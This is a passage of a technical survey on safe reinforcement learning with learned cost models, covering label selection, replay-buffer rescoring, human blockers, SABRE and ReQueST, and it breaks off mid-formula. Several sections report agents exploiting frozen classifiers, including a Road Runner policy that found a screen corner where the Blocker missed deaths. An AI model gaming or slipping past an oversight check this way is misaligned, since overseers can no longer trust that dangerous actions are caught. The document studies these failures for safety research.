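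On Circle, Doggo's reward was 2.00 with the transferred costs and 2.69 with the true ones, and its share of unsafe steps was 0.18% with the transferred costs and 0.63% with the true ones. On Goal, where the limit was 40, Doggo had a reward of 1.20 and a cost of 37.31 with the transferred costs, and a reward of 1.45 and a cost of 40.86 with the true ones. These figures are averages over three runs.

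This is a better outcome than McKinney and colleagues had when they trained new agents on frozen reward models. One likely reason is that an obstacle is equally dangerous to both robots, and the cost model used only the features they share. But Doggo was also a weak test of the cost model. It earned a reward of only 1.20 on Goal, compared with 24.65 for the Point robot, so it may never have become skilled enough to reach the states where the model was wrong. The transfer results don't show what a more capable robot would do with the same frozen model.

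### Reducing the number of labels

Li and colleagues reran RLSF to compare it with their own method, and it performed poorly. On their Goal task, with a cost limit of 20, the policy earned a reward of 5.78, compared with 23.50 for PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs. The policy's learned cost was 89.52, although its true cost was only 8.20. They attribute the poor performance to labels that covered whole trajectories.

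This is consistent with the original results, because Chirra and colleagues labelled every step on Goal and found that longer segments led to larger overestimates and lower rewards. RLSF seems to work on obstacle tasks when labels are extremely detailed and to become overcautious otherwise. Li and colleagues allowed each method 20,000 queries, compared with 7.9 million labels in the original experiment.

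Their alternative trains the cost model on existing data and then adds fresh labels, using 18,000 of those queries before policy training and 2,000 during it. Each fresh batch also corrects the model's overall level of caution through a setting that Li and colleagues call the dead zone.

The dead zone is a margin, $\delta$. An ordinary cost model learns to give unsafe trajectories a score above 0, but this one learns to push them above $\delta$, which stretches the upper tail of the predicted costs. During policy training, the method adjusts $\delta$ to reduce

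$$\big(\hat P_{\text{unsafe}}-P_{\text{unsafe}}\big)^2$$

where $\hat P_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the share of the batch that the model scores as unsafe and $P_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the share that the labeller marked unsafe. If the labeller marks 10 of 50 trajectories unsafe and the model flags only 4, the model is underestimating danger and needs a larger margin. Matching the two shares doesn't ensure that the model flags the right trajectories, since it could flag 10 safe ones and miss all 10 unsafe ones. The individual labels have to correct that kind of error.

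Compared with a version that had no fresh labels, this online stage brought the true cost on Goal under the limit. On Push, where the limit was 35, the cost fell from 37.48 to 34.86 and the reward fell from 3.77 to 3.20. Costs varied by several points between runs, so the difference on Push could be partly chance. The online stage also combines new labels with an adjustable margin, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

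The early data in this experiment were unusually good because they came from an agent trained on the true costs. They probably covered many of the states that a skilled, safe policy visits. Developers who don't know the true cost have no such agent. With poorer early data, a cost model without online labels would probably do worse, and retraining could help more than these results suggest. A program supplied the labels for the robot tasks here too.

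Labellers can also give more information with each label. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) pause training at intervals and show the user the trajectories that score best under the current reward. The user marks unwanted behaviour and explains what is wrong with it. If the user says that a car changed lanes too often, the method creates many examples from that one label by keeping the car's sideways position and randomising everything else.

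A model trained on these examples predicts how many times the user has marked a behaviour, and its output becomes a penalty on the reward. The penalty has a fixed weight instead of a Lagrange multiplier, but the penalty itself grows each time the user marks the same behaviour again, much as a multiplier grows while cost is over the limit. There is no explicit limit here, so the user has to decide when the agent is safe enough. Gajcin and colleagues corrected faulty rewards in three simulated tasks, again with simulated feedback.

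### Recomputing the scores in a replay buffer

Relabelling can mean asking a labeller about new behaviour. Researchers also use the word for recomputing old scores after the learned model has changed, which involves no labeller.

RLSF doesn't need this step because it uses PPO, an on-policy algorithm. It scores trajectories from the current policy with the latest cost model, learns from them and then discards them. Off-policy algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times, which greatly reduces the number of steps the agent has to take. But if the buffer stores a score with each step, those scores go out of date when the cost model changes.

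The three-region example from the start of this report shows the effect. Region C is unsafe and earns a reward of 9, while the safe region A earns 5. Suppose the agent has stored 900 steps in C, all with a cost of 0 because the cost model missed the danger. A labeller then catches the mistake, and the retrained model gives C a cost of 1. With a penalty weight of 6, a step in C is now worth less than a step in A:

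| Cost stored for a step in C | Reward minus penalty | Better region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (old score) | 9 − 6 × 0 = 9 | C |
| 1 (recomputed score) | 9 − 6 × 1 = 3 | A |

If nobody recomputes the old scores, the agent keeps learning from 900 examples in which C appears safe. New visits to C enter the buffer with a cost of 1, but C looks worse than A only once its average cost exceeds two-thirds. If the penalty weight stays the same and the old examples stay in the buffer, that takes more than 1,800 further steps in C, even though the cost model has already learned that C is unsafe. Recomputing the scores removes this delay and requires no new labels.

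*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) uses this technique with a reward model. The agent learns from pairwise comparisons, and the method rescores the whole replay buffer every time the reward model changes. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per version, rescoring significantly improved performance. A scripted teacher made the comparisons, and the tests measured walking rather than safety. But outdated scores are also a problem for a cost model, and the consequences could be worse, because an outdated cost of 0 encourages unsafe behaviour.

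PEBBLE also begins with an exploration period that rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has visited. This gives the teacher more varied behaviour to compare than an untrained policy would, and it further improved the results. It could also help a cost model, since early labels would cover more of the environment. On a physical robot, however, rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states before the cost model works would be dangerous.

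Rescoring has two limits. First, the agent's estimates of long-term cost were trained on the old scores, so they need further updates before they reflect the new ones. Second, the buffer contains behaviour from many old policies, so its average cost is not the current policy's cost, even if the scores are accurate. Developers still need fresh trajectories or a correction for this difference to adjust the Lagrange multiplier correctly.

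### Treating the policy's own states as failures

Some robotics researchers update the learned model with far fewer human labels by assuming what most of the labels would be. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm from camera images. A classifier estimated the probability that an image showed a finished task, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. If the classifier is trained only once, in advance, the policy can exploit it just as it can any other frozen model.

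Their method keeps updating the classifier from two sources:

- **Automatic failures.** Every state the policy visits becomes an example of failure, while the examples of success come from the user. If the policy finds a state that fools the classifier, that state soon appears among the failures, and its score drops.
- **Questions to the user.** At fixed intervals, the method picks the state since the last question that the classifier rates most likely to be a success, and asks the user whether it is one. If the user says yes, the state joins the examples of success.

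The questions target high-scoring states because only these can be failures that the classifier mistakes for successes, which the policy could exploit. Once the robot starts to succeed, the automatic labels mark its successes as failures too, and successes confirmed through the questions help to balance these errors.

The experiments used a physical robot and 80 example images of success for each task. Users answered 25 questions during training on the pushing task, 50 on the cloth task and 75 on the book task, which was less than 1% of the robot's steps. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

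| Task | Classifier trained once | Questions only | Automatic failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Training took between 90 minutes and four hours per task. The classifier is a reward model, but the results are encouraging for retraining in general because a few answers made a large difference on a real machine. Singh and colleagues also avoid outdated scores in the replay buffer by calculating rewards with the current classifier each time the agent reuses a step, instead of storing them.

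The automatic labels are harder to apply to a cost model. In the robot tasks, "failure" is nearly always the right label at first, because an untrained robot hardly ever puts a book on a shelf by accident. The equivalent for a cost model would be to label every visited state "unsafe" unless it resembled known safe examples. If a policy is unsafe in 1% of its steps, 99% of those labels would be wrong. They would push the policy back towards the safe examples and make it hard to learn anything new. Labelling every visited state "safe" would be worse, because each visit to a dangerous state the cost model had missed would further train the model to predict that the state is safe.

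An automatic "unsafe" label could still be useful for states far from any labelled data, where RLSF's formula gives 0/0. It would replace a possible false negative with a probable false positive until a labeller checked the state. The policy would then tend to avoid the state, so a labeller would need to check it soon after the first visit.

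## Which of the newly visited states should be sent to a labeller?

Labellers can't check everything a policy does. In the RLSF experiments, a training run generated on the order of 10,000 trajectories, and the labeller saw on the order of 1,000. Ideally, developers would pick the trajectories whose labels would improve the policy most, but Chirra and colleagues note that this is computationally intractable, so developers use simpler selection rules. For safety, a rule should above all find false negatives.

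### Four selection rules

| Rule | What it sends to the labeller | False negatives it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | A random selection of visited states | Rare ones |
| Entropy | States whose predicted chance of being safe is near one half | Those the model confidently scores as safe |
| Ensemble disagreement | States on which several models give different predictions | Those that every model scores as safe |
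| Novelty | States unlike any the labeller has seen | Those that resemble states the labeller has seen |

**Uniform sampling** ignores the cost model's output, so a state the model is confidently wrong about is as likely to reach the labeller as any other. It tends to miss dangerous regions that the policy rarely visits. If a dangerous region makes up 0.1% of visited states, 100 random labels have only about a 10% chance of including a state from it, whereas ten labels will almost certainly include one if the policy spends half its time there.

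Labelling randomly chosen states also shows how accurate the cost model is on the current policy's states. If a labeller checks 200 random states that the model scored as safe and finds four unsafe, then about 2% of the states scored as safe are unsafe. The other rules deliberately pick unusual states, so their labels don't give this estimate directly.

**Entropy** measures how undecided a single model is. If $p$ is the predicted probability that a state is safe, the entropy in bits is

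$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of the model's prediction is 1 bit when $p$, the predicted probability that a state is safe, is 0.5, and about 0.08 bits when $p$ is 0.99. Ranking states by entropy therefore puts an unsafe state with a score of 0.6 high on the list for labelling and one with a score of 0.99 near the bottom. This is a serious weakness if the cost is graded instead of 0 or 1, because the policy then has a reason to seek out the states that the model most confidently scores as safe.

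Entropy is also high when labels conflict. With RLSF's segment labels, a safe state that often comes just before a crash can keep a predicted probability of being safe near 0.5 however many labels it receives, so an entropy rule may keep selecting it for labelling.

**Ensemble disagreement** requires several models, usually trained on the same labels from different random starting points. If five models give a new state safety scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.3 and 0.2, the spread suggests that the labels don't determine whether the state is safe. If all five give 0.99, the state isn't sent to a labeller, even if it is unsafe. Models with the same training data can easily make the same mistake. For instance, if no labelled example contains a person, all five might treat a person as open floor.

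### How novelty sampling works

RLSF uses novelty, which doesn't depend on the model's predictions. Chirra and colleagues call a state novel if it doesn't appear in the labelled data, and they send a trajectory to the labeller if it contains at least $e$ novel states, where $e$ is a threshold that developers choose.

Robots hardly ever return to exactly the same state, so the method has to group similar states before it can count them. It does this with SimHash, which turns a state into a short code:

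$$\phi(s)=\operatorname{sgn}(As)$$

1. **Write the state as a list of numbers**, $s$, such as speeds and distances to obstacles.
2. **Multiply it by a fixed random matrix**, $A$. Each of the matrix's $n$ rows is a random direction.
3. **Keep only the signs.** Each sign records which side of a random boundary the state lies on. The $n$ signs together form the code.
4. **Look up the code's count**, which records how often the labeller has seen states with that code. If the count is zero, the state is novel.
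5. **Update the counts** if the trajectory goes to the labeller.

States that the policy has visited but the labeller hasn't seen are still considered novel. The algorithm printed in the paper reverses this test and checks for counts above zero. This appears to be a mistake, because every count starts at zero, so no trajectory would ever qualify for a first label.

The code length $n$ sets how finely the method divides up the states. Two states separated by an angle $\theta$ (in radians) get the same code with probability $(1-\theta/\pi)^n$. For an angle of 10 degrees, this is about 56% with 10 signs and 10% with 40. Short codes group more states together and so need fewer labels, but they make it more likely that a dangerous state shares a code with a safe one that the labeller has already seen.

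Novelty can therefore catch a confident mistake in an unfamiliar place, but it has gaps of its own:

- **Brief dangers.** If $e$ is 10 and a robot touches a new kind of obstacle for three steps, the trajectory may not qualify.
- **New actions in familiar states.** The counts ignore actions, because performance got worse when Chirra and colleagues included them. A car that brakes late on a familiar road might not trigger a query until it reaches an unfamiliar state.
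- **Differences in scale.** Doubling every number in a state leaves its code unchanged. If speeds dominate the list, a fast robot could share a code with a slow one.

### Do these rules beat random selection?

Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with random selection and entropy sampling. They tested both alternatives with a fixed number of queries per round and with a number that fell over time. Novelty sampling used about 1,950 queries on average, so they gave each alternative 2,000. Novelty sampling did best, followed by entropy sampling and then random selection. For the two alternatives, the falling schedule did better than the fixed one.

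These results are averages over only three runs with error-free simulated labels, and the experiments left out ensembles because training several networks takes a lot of compute. The entropy rule also ranked whole trajectories by their average entropy, so a few uncertain steps in a long trajectory would barely have affected its rank.

Novelty sampling also determines how many labels to request, and the number falls as the policy's behaviour becomes familiar. Some of its advantage may come from better timing, because the alternatives followed preset schedules. The drawback is that developers can't set the number of labels in advance. Across the benchmark tasks, the average number of labelled trajectories ranged from about 650 to 7,900.

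In a separate check, Chirra and colleagues trained a cost model for 250,000 steps and tested its predictions on the next 50,000. The model was less accurate on novel trajectories than on familiar ones, which supports the assumption behind the rule. However, accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, so the result doesn't show that novelty is especially good at finding dangers the model misses.

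Experiments with reward models give mixed results for using ensemble disagreement to choose what to label. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random in their Atari experiments because ensemble disagreement had worked no better and had slowed updates to the reward model. They give no figures for this comparison.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite on a simulated four-legged robot. Over ten runs with each rule, both uncertainty rules, disagreement and entropy, beat random selection. Simulated teachers compared pairs of clips, and one kind of teacher could call two clips equally good. It did so more often for pairs chosen by the uncertainty rules, yet those rules still produced the best policies.

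Lee and colleagues also tested coverage sampling, which picks clips spread widely across the available behaviour. It was no better than random selection and took longer. This need not conflict with the RLSF result, because the two methods seek variety differently. Coverage sampling spreads queries across a batch of candidates, whereas RLSF compares each trajectory with what the labeller has already seen. Unlike Chirra and colleagues, Lee and colleagues found little benefit from changing the number of queries over time.

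No rule clearly outperforms the others in these results, and only the RLSF comparison involves a cost model. Keeping part of the labelling budget for random selection is a sensible precaution, whatever rule governs the rest. Random selection can find mistakes that entropy, disagreement and novelty all miss, as long as the policy visits the affected states often enough.

### Choosing labels from a fixed dataset

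Two recent papers study how to allocate a limited number of reward labels. Both use fixed datasets of past behaviour, so the policy never collects new data in response to the labels. They can show which labels are valuable, but not how well a rule for choosing them works as the policy moves into new states.

Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, revealed the rewards for selected states and normally set all the others to zero. They didn't train a reward model. No selection rule won on every task, as these two show:

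| Task | Share of states labelled | Random states | States common in the dataset | States the current policy visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | 50% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CliffWalk | 30% | −1,274.6 | −462.5 | −93.0 |

The figures are average total rewards, so higher is better. "Random states" gives every distinct state the same chance of being labelled, however rarely it appears. The random selection in the RLSF and Atari experiments instead drew from the policy's own behaviour, so it favoured common states.

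In TwoRooms, the agent has to pass through a narrow opening that the dataset rarely includes, so rules that favour common states tend to miss it. In CliffWalk, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and incurs a large penalty if it falls. A reward of zero on the unlabelled cliff hides this penalty, so the current policy probably walks into the cliff. Labelling the states that this policy visits then reveals the penalty, and is much more effective than labelling the states that the old policy visited.

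Chaudhari and colleagues also searched for the best selections of states to label, guided by the true performance of the resulting policies. On tasks with traps or other penalty states, the best selections included those states early, even when the budget was small. Developers can't run this search without a way to measure true performance, but the result supports prioritising likely dangers.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, do train a reward model on the labels. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, a limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one. The labels affect this limit through the reward model's uncertainty on the states that the best policy would visit. Uncertainty elsewhere doesn't matter. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so their method, SURE, scores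 each candidate label with an approximation:

$$\text{score}=\rho\times\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the reward model's uncertainty about a state and action. The other factor, $\rho$, is higher if the state is likely to lead to states that currently look valuable. It also gives some weight to states that are common in the dataset, in case the current estimates of value are wrong.

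The table shows the share of states that needed labels under each rule for the policy to reach 95% of the performance it achieves when every reward is labelled. The results are averages over 50 trials.

| Task | Random states | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | SURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 2.25% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 0.20% |
| Large maze | 2.88% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 0.15% |
| HalfCheetah | 7.06% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 0.71% |

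In the mazes, selecting states by uncertainty alone was barely better than selecting them at random, because a reward model can be uncertain about many places that a good policy never visits. Selecting by uncertainty helped much more on HalfCheetah, the running robot. The benefit of an uncertainty rule therefore depends on the task, which may be one reason ensembles helped on the four-legged robot but not in Atari.

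SURE's measure of uncertainty also differs from entropy because it depends on which kinds of states already have labels, not on what the model predicts, so a confident prediction doesn't lower it. In this respect it is closer to novelty. On the maze and running tasks, however, the method has to learn which features describe a state, and if those features leave out something dangerous, the uncertainty will be too low.

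A version for cost models could favour states that are poorly covered by labels, easy to reach, high in reward and currently scored as safe, because a false negative there would attract the policy. Neither paper tests such a rule.

### Why false positives are harder to correct

All the rules that select from the current policy's behaviour can only choose states that the policy visits. As Chirra and colleagues point out, the policy therefore exposes false negatives to the labeller but avoids false positives, so these may never be corrected. In the three-region example, even one random label reveals the missed danger in C, because the policy soon spends all its time there.

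Suppose there is also a safe region E with a reward of 7, and the model wrongly gives it a cost of 1. The policy avoids E for the same reason it avoids real dangers. It settles in the safe region A, which earns 5, so it loses 2 points of reward at every step. No selection rule can fix this, because E never appears among the candidates. A policy that sometimes acts at random may enter E, but training makes these visits rarer as the penalty takes effect.

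This is safer than the reverse, since the errors that last are mostly cautious ones. A false negative can also last if visiting the unsafe state earns the policy no extra reward. The error would then do no harm until something changed, such as a new reward function that rewarded visiting that state.

Even a state the policy visits may not be labelled. A novelty rule stops sending queries once everything looks familiar, so if C shares its codes with states the labeller has already seen, the policy could stay there indefinitely without triggering a query. An entropy rule with a fixed budget would keep sending queries, but it might choose borderline states elsewhere as long as the policy still visited them.

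### Asking people about constraints directly

An agent that can plan ahead doesn't have to visit a state before asking about it. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent treats every side effect as forbidden unless the user has explicitly permitted it. To avoid being too cautious, it asks the user about the side effects that matter most to its plans.

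In one example, a person tells a robot to turn off a switch. Boxes, doors and a carpet lie between the robot and the switch, and the robot doesn't know which of them it may disturb. It starts with the best plan that has no side effects, and it can ask one question about whether certain side effects are acceptable.

The robot chooses the question by minimax regret, which means making the largest possible regret as small as it can be. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret as the value that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true situation.

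For example, suppose the robot has three routes, with made-up rewards:

- A long route with no side effects earns 2.
- A route that leaves a door open earns 8.
- A route that dirties the carpet and moves a box earns 10.

If the question can cover two side effects, there are three possible questions:

| Question covers | Worst case | Robot earns | Best permitted route earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
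| Carpet and box | The user forbids at least one, but the door was fine | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Carpet and door | The user allows the carpet and forbids the door, but the box was fine | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Box and door | The user allows the box and forbids the door, but the carpet was fine | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the box. A simpler rule that ranked side effects one at a time would start with the door, because only the door opens up a better route by itself. Checking every possible question, as in this table, soon becomes slow when there are many side effects. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a short version of the same work, reports that the method was much faster than a more exhaustive search and chose better questions than the best known heuristic.

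This method has the opposite strengths to the retraining loop. The agent starts with many false positives because it treats everything it hasn't asked about as forbidden, and its questions remove the ones that most hurt its performance. It should have no false negatives if the user's answers are right and the list of side effects is complete. But someone has to write that list, and the agent needs a model of its surroundings good enough to predict what each plan will change. A robot that learns from camera images usually has neither the list nor such a model.

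Sometimes even the safest known plan has an unapproved side effect. For this case, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) presents a method that asks questions until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, using as few questions as possible on average.

Proving that a policy is good can take more questions than finding it. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) used regret to choose questions about 50 unknown rewards. This method found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, but needed up to about 100 to prove a policy optimal.

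*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) also assumes that the rewards are known and the constraints are not. The agent chooses one option from a set, and whether an option is allowed depends on a weighted sum of its features. The agent asks questions to identify the best option that satisfies the constraint. In a driving simulation, it needed far fewer questions than alternative methods. The learned constraints were also more robust to changes in the driving scenario than preferences written into the reward.

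Another approach lets the person decide when to give feedback. In *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023), a supervisor watches the agent and stops it when its behaviour looks dangerous. A stop doesn't identify which state was dangerous, so the method uses a probabilistic model of when people intervene to infer which states probably were. The agent learned the safety constraints in a simulated environment. For the thesis behind the paper, *Learning constraints from human stop-feedbacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Poletti also collected feedback from 100 volunteers, whose stops matched the model reasonably well.

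A supervisor can stop the agent in a state that the cost model confidently scores as safe, which an entropy rule would never select. But someone has to watch the agent constantly and react before it does any damage.

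## Can dangerous states be labelled before the agent enters them?

If labellers see only the states that the agent has visited, the agent has to enter a danger before anyone can label it. Suppose labellers check a random share $q$ of trajectories. On average, $1/q$ trajectories will enter a missed danger for each label that reveals it. If the cost model has missed $M$ separate dangers and needs $k$ labels to learn each one, the expected number of violations is

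$$\frac{Mk}{q}$$

With 20 missed dangers, five labels for each and one trajectory in ten checked, the agent commits 1,000 violations. A better selection rule can reduce this number, but not below $Mk = 100$, because every label still requires a violation.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can need similar numbers of failures. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a standard agent in a simulated arena with open edges and penalised every fall. Even in the best case, the agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge.

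To prevent a violation, the label has to come before it. A person can stop the agent just before it acts, the agent can ask about an action before trying it, or a labeller can judge behaviour that has only been simulated.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a person between the agent and its environment:

1. **Watch.** The person sees the current state and the action that the agent proposes.
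2. **Block.** If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
3. **Imitate.** A classifier called the Blocker learns from the record of which actions the person blocked.
4. **Hand over.** When the Blocker performs well on held-out data, it replaces the person and keeps blocking from then on.

The Blocker is a kind of cost model, but it blocks actions instead of penalising them, so the policy can't accept a penalty in exchange for more reward. Because a false negative lets a catastrophic action through, the researchers set the blocking threshold low, which also blocked some safe actions.

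They tested the method on three Atari games and chose catastrophes that a last-moment change of action could prevent. Two of the researchers watched every frame of the slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
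| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were no longer blocked after the first phase. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the policy kept forgetting to avoid the forbidden zone and had to enter it again to relearn. A permanent Blocker prevents the damage even when the policy forgets.

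### How the policy got past the Blocker in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the agent can gain points by dying. If it dies at the right moment on Level 1, it repeats part of the level, where it scores more easily than on Level 2. The policy therefore benefits from any way of dying that the Blocker misses.

With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. This position looks different from the rest of the level, which is presumably why the Blocker missed the danger. As in the experiments with frozen reward models, the Blocker stayed frozen while the policy moved into unfamiliar states.

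The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames in the Blocker's training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 2,000 to 100 per million frames. They report adding no labels from the new route, so mistakes in the old labels probably caused much of the problem. The experiment doesn't show how much it would have helped to label the corner itself.

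Saunders and colleagues suggest repeating the human oversight phase as the agent's behaviour changes. In this retraining round, the person would stop each new danger instead of recording it afterwards.

### The cost of watching

The time that a person has to spend watching is

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where $t$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs in its training data. In Pong, $t$ was 0.8 seconds, $\rho$ was 166 and $N$ was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

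Watching the agent becomes less efficient as it becomes safer. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

Human oversight also takes longer when dangers are hard to reach. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing the agent would take at least a year, and they conclude that their implementation wouldn't scale to such games.

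One way to save the person's time is to call them only when a rule, such as a novelty test, indicates that the agent is approaching somewhere unfamiliar. Saunders and colleagues point out that this rule must have no false negatives of its own. If it misses a new danger, nobody is watching when the agent gets there.

Watching also fails if the person or the Blocker reacts too late. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Before each action, the world model predicts the next several steps and four Blockers score them. If the predicted chance of a catastrophe is too high, a planner chooses a different action.

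In one of their tasks, a puck could move 0.025 units per step but change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needed 13 steps to stop from full speed. Blocking only at the last moment failed, while looking ahead almost eliminated catastrophes. On harder tasks with a robot arm and a four-legged robot, looking ahead reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them.

Oversight took three to five hours per task, partly because Xu and colleagues made dangers more common. They sometimes started the agent near an obstacle, and they hid the penalty for collisions so that the agent wouldn't learn to avoid them too soon. Both measures reduce $\rho$. On a physical robot, these measures would be sensible only if the person could reliably stop every collision.

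### Acting only where every candidate rule agrees

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proves that, under strong assumptions, an agent can learn what is unsafe without taking any unsafe actions. Developers first choose a class of possible safety functions, each of which classifies every action in every state as safe or unsafe. The paper's algorithm, SABRE, keeps all the functions that are consistent with the labels so far, rather than fitting one cost model. The region of disagreement is the set of states in which these functions disagree about at least one action.

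1. **Restrict the policy** to actions that all the remaining functions classify as safe.
2. **Explore.** Within this restriction, train a policy that earns a reward of 1 for each step in the region of disagreement and 0 elsewhere.
3. **Label.** Between episodes, ask the labeller about the disputed actions in the states that this policy reached.
4. **Discard** the functions that contradict the new labels, and explore again. After a set number of repeats, update the restriction in step 1.
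5. **Train on the real reward** once exploration is over, using only actions that the remaining functions agree are safe.

The labels in step 3 concern actions the agent hasn't taken. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that mustn't roll down the stairs. It could stop near the top step, then later send its owner the camera image and ask whether moving forward would have been safe.

Under the assumptions below, the agent never takes an unsafe action, during training or afterwards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy also earns a total reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

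- **A correct class.** The true safety function is one of the functions in the class, and every label is correct.
- **A safe fallback.** The agent starts with one policy that developers know is safe, such as staying still.
- **A capable learning algorithm.** For any reward, it can find a nearly optimal policy while following only the policies it is allowed to use.
- **Limited complexity.** A small number of policies can cover the states that safe policies reach, and functions that are close to the true one disagree on only a small share of states.

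The number of labels is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(A\,H^2\,d_\Pi\,d_\theta^2\,d_{VC}\,\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The three $d$ terms measure the complexity of the environment, the amount of disagreement and the richness of the class. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

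The bound on the number of episodes grows at least in proportion to $H^4/\varepsilon$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by at least ten. The same reduction roughly doubles the bound on labels.

Bennett and colleagues ran a small test of SABRE in an artificial environment with five-step episodes. SABRE nearly reached the best possible reward within 7,000 episodes, took no unsafe actions and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. Ordinary PPO earned a similar reward but took many unsafe actions. SABRE earned negative rewards for most of its training because it first explored a low-reward path on which it could learn about safety faster.

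### An example with one unknown threshold

Suppose a robot meets one gap in the floor per episode, with a random width between 0 and 100 mm. It can cross or turn back, and turning back is always safe. Crossing is safe up to a threshold of 60 mm, but the robot doesn't know this value. The class contains every possible threshold.

A labeller has said that crossing a 20 mm gap is safe and crossing a 70 mm gap is not. The threshold must then lie between 20 and 70 mm.

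| New gap | Remaining thresholds | Robot's action | Asks for a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mm | All classify crossing as safe | Crosses | No |
| 45 mm | Disagree | Turns back | Yes |
| 85 mm | All classify crossing as unsafe | Turns back | No |

If the labeller says that 45 mm is safe, the range narrows to 45–70 mm. An ordinary cost model might learn a single threshold that fits the same labels, such as 65 mm, and the robot would then fall into a 62 mm gap, whereas SABRE's robot would turn back and ask the labeller.

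If the labeller answers after each episode, a robot that starts with no labels asks about 14 questions on average in the first 1,000 episodes and only about five more in the next 9,000. After 1,000 episodes, the range of possible thresholds is typically about 0.2 mm wide.

Now suppose that the robot's wheels also jam in gaps between 5 and 10 mm wide. No single threshold describes this rule, so the true safety function lies outside the class. Once the labeller has marked 20 mm as safe, every remaining threshold classifies an 8 mm gap as safe, so the robot crosses it without requesting a label and jams. Even after the accident, it doesn't request labels for gaps of this size, because the remaining thresholds all still classify them as safe.

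Bennett and colleagues say that depending on a correct class is a major limitation. A single wrong label can also break the guarantee. If the labeller marks a 70 mm gap as safe, the robot discards the true threshold and will cross a 65 mm gap.

A richer class of rules would make this kind of failure less likely but require more labels. If the class also allowed for one unsafe band of small gaps, the robot would ask about an 8 mm gap before crossing it. But if the class allowed every possible rule, the robot could learn nothing about other widths from a label for one, and it could cross only gaps whose exact widths the labeller had approved.

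Cost models are usually neural networks, and developers have no practical way to check whether all the networks that fit the labels agree. Bennett and colleagues used linear safety functions in their test, which made the check a standard optimisation problem.

### Labelling imagined behaviour

With SABRE, the agent still has to reach a state before it can ask about an action there. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* introduced ReQueST, which removes this requirement. A world model generates imagined trajectories, a labeller marks their steps as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model learns from the labels.

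ReQueST searches for trajectories that would be useful to label. For each question, it looks for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

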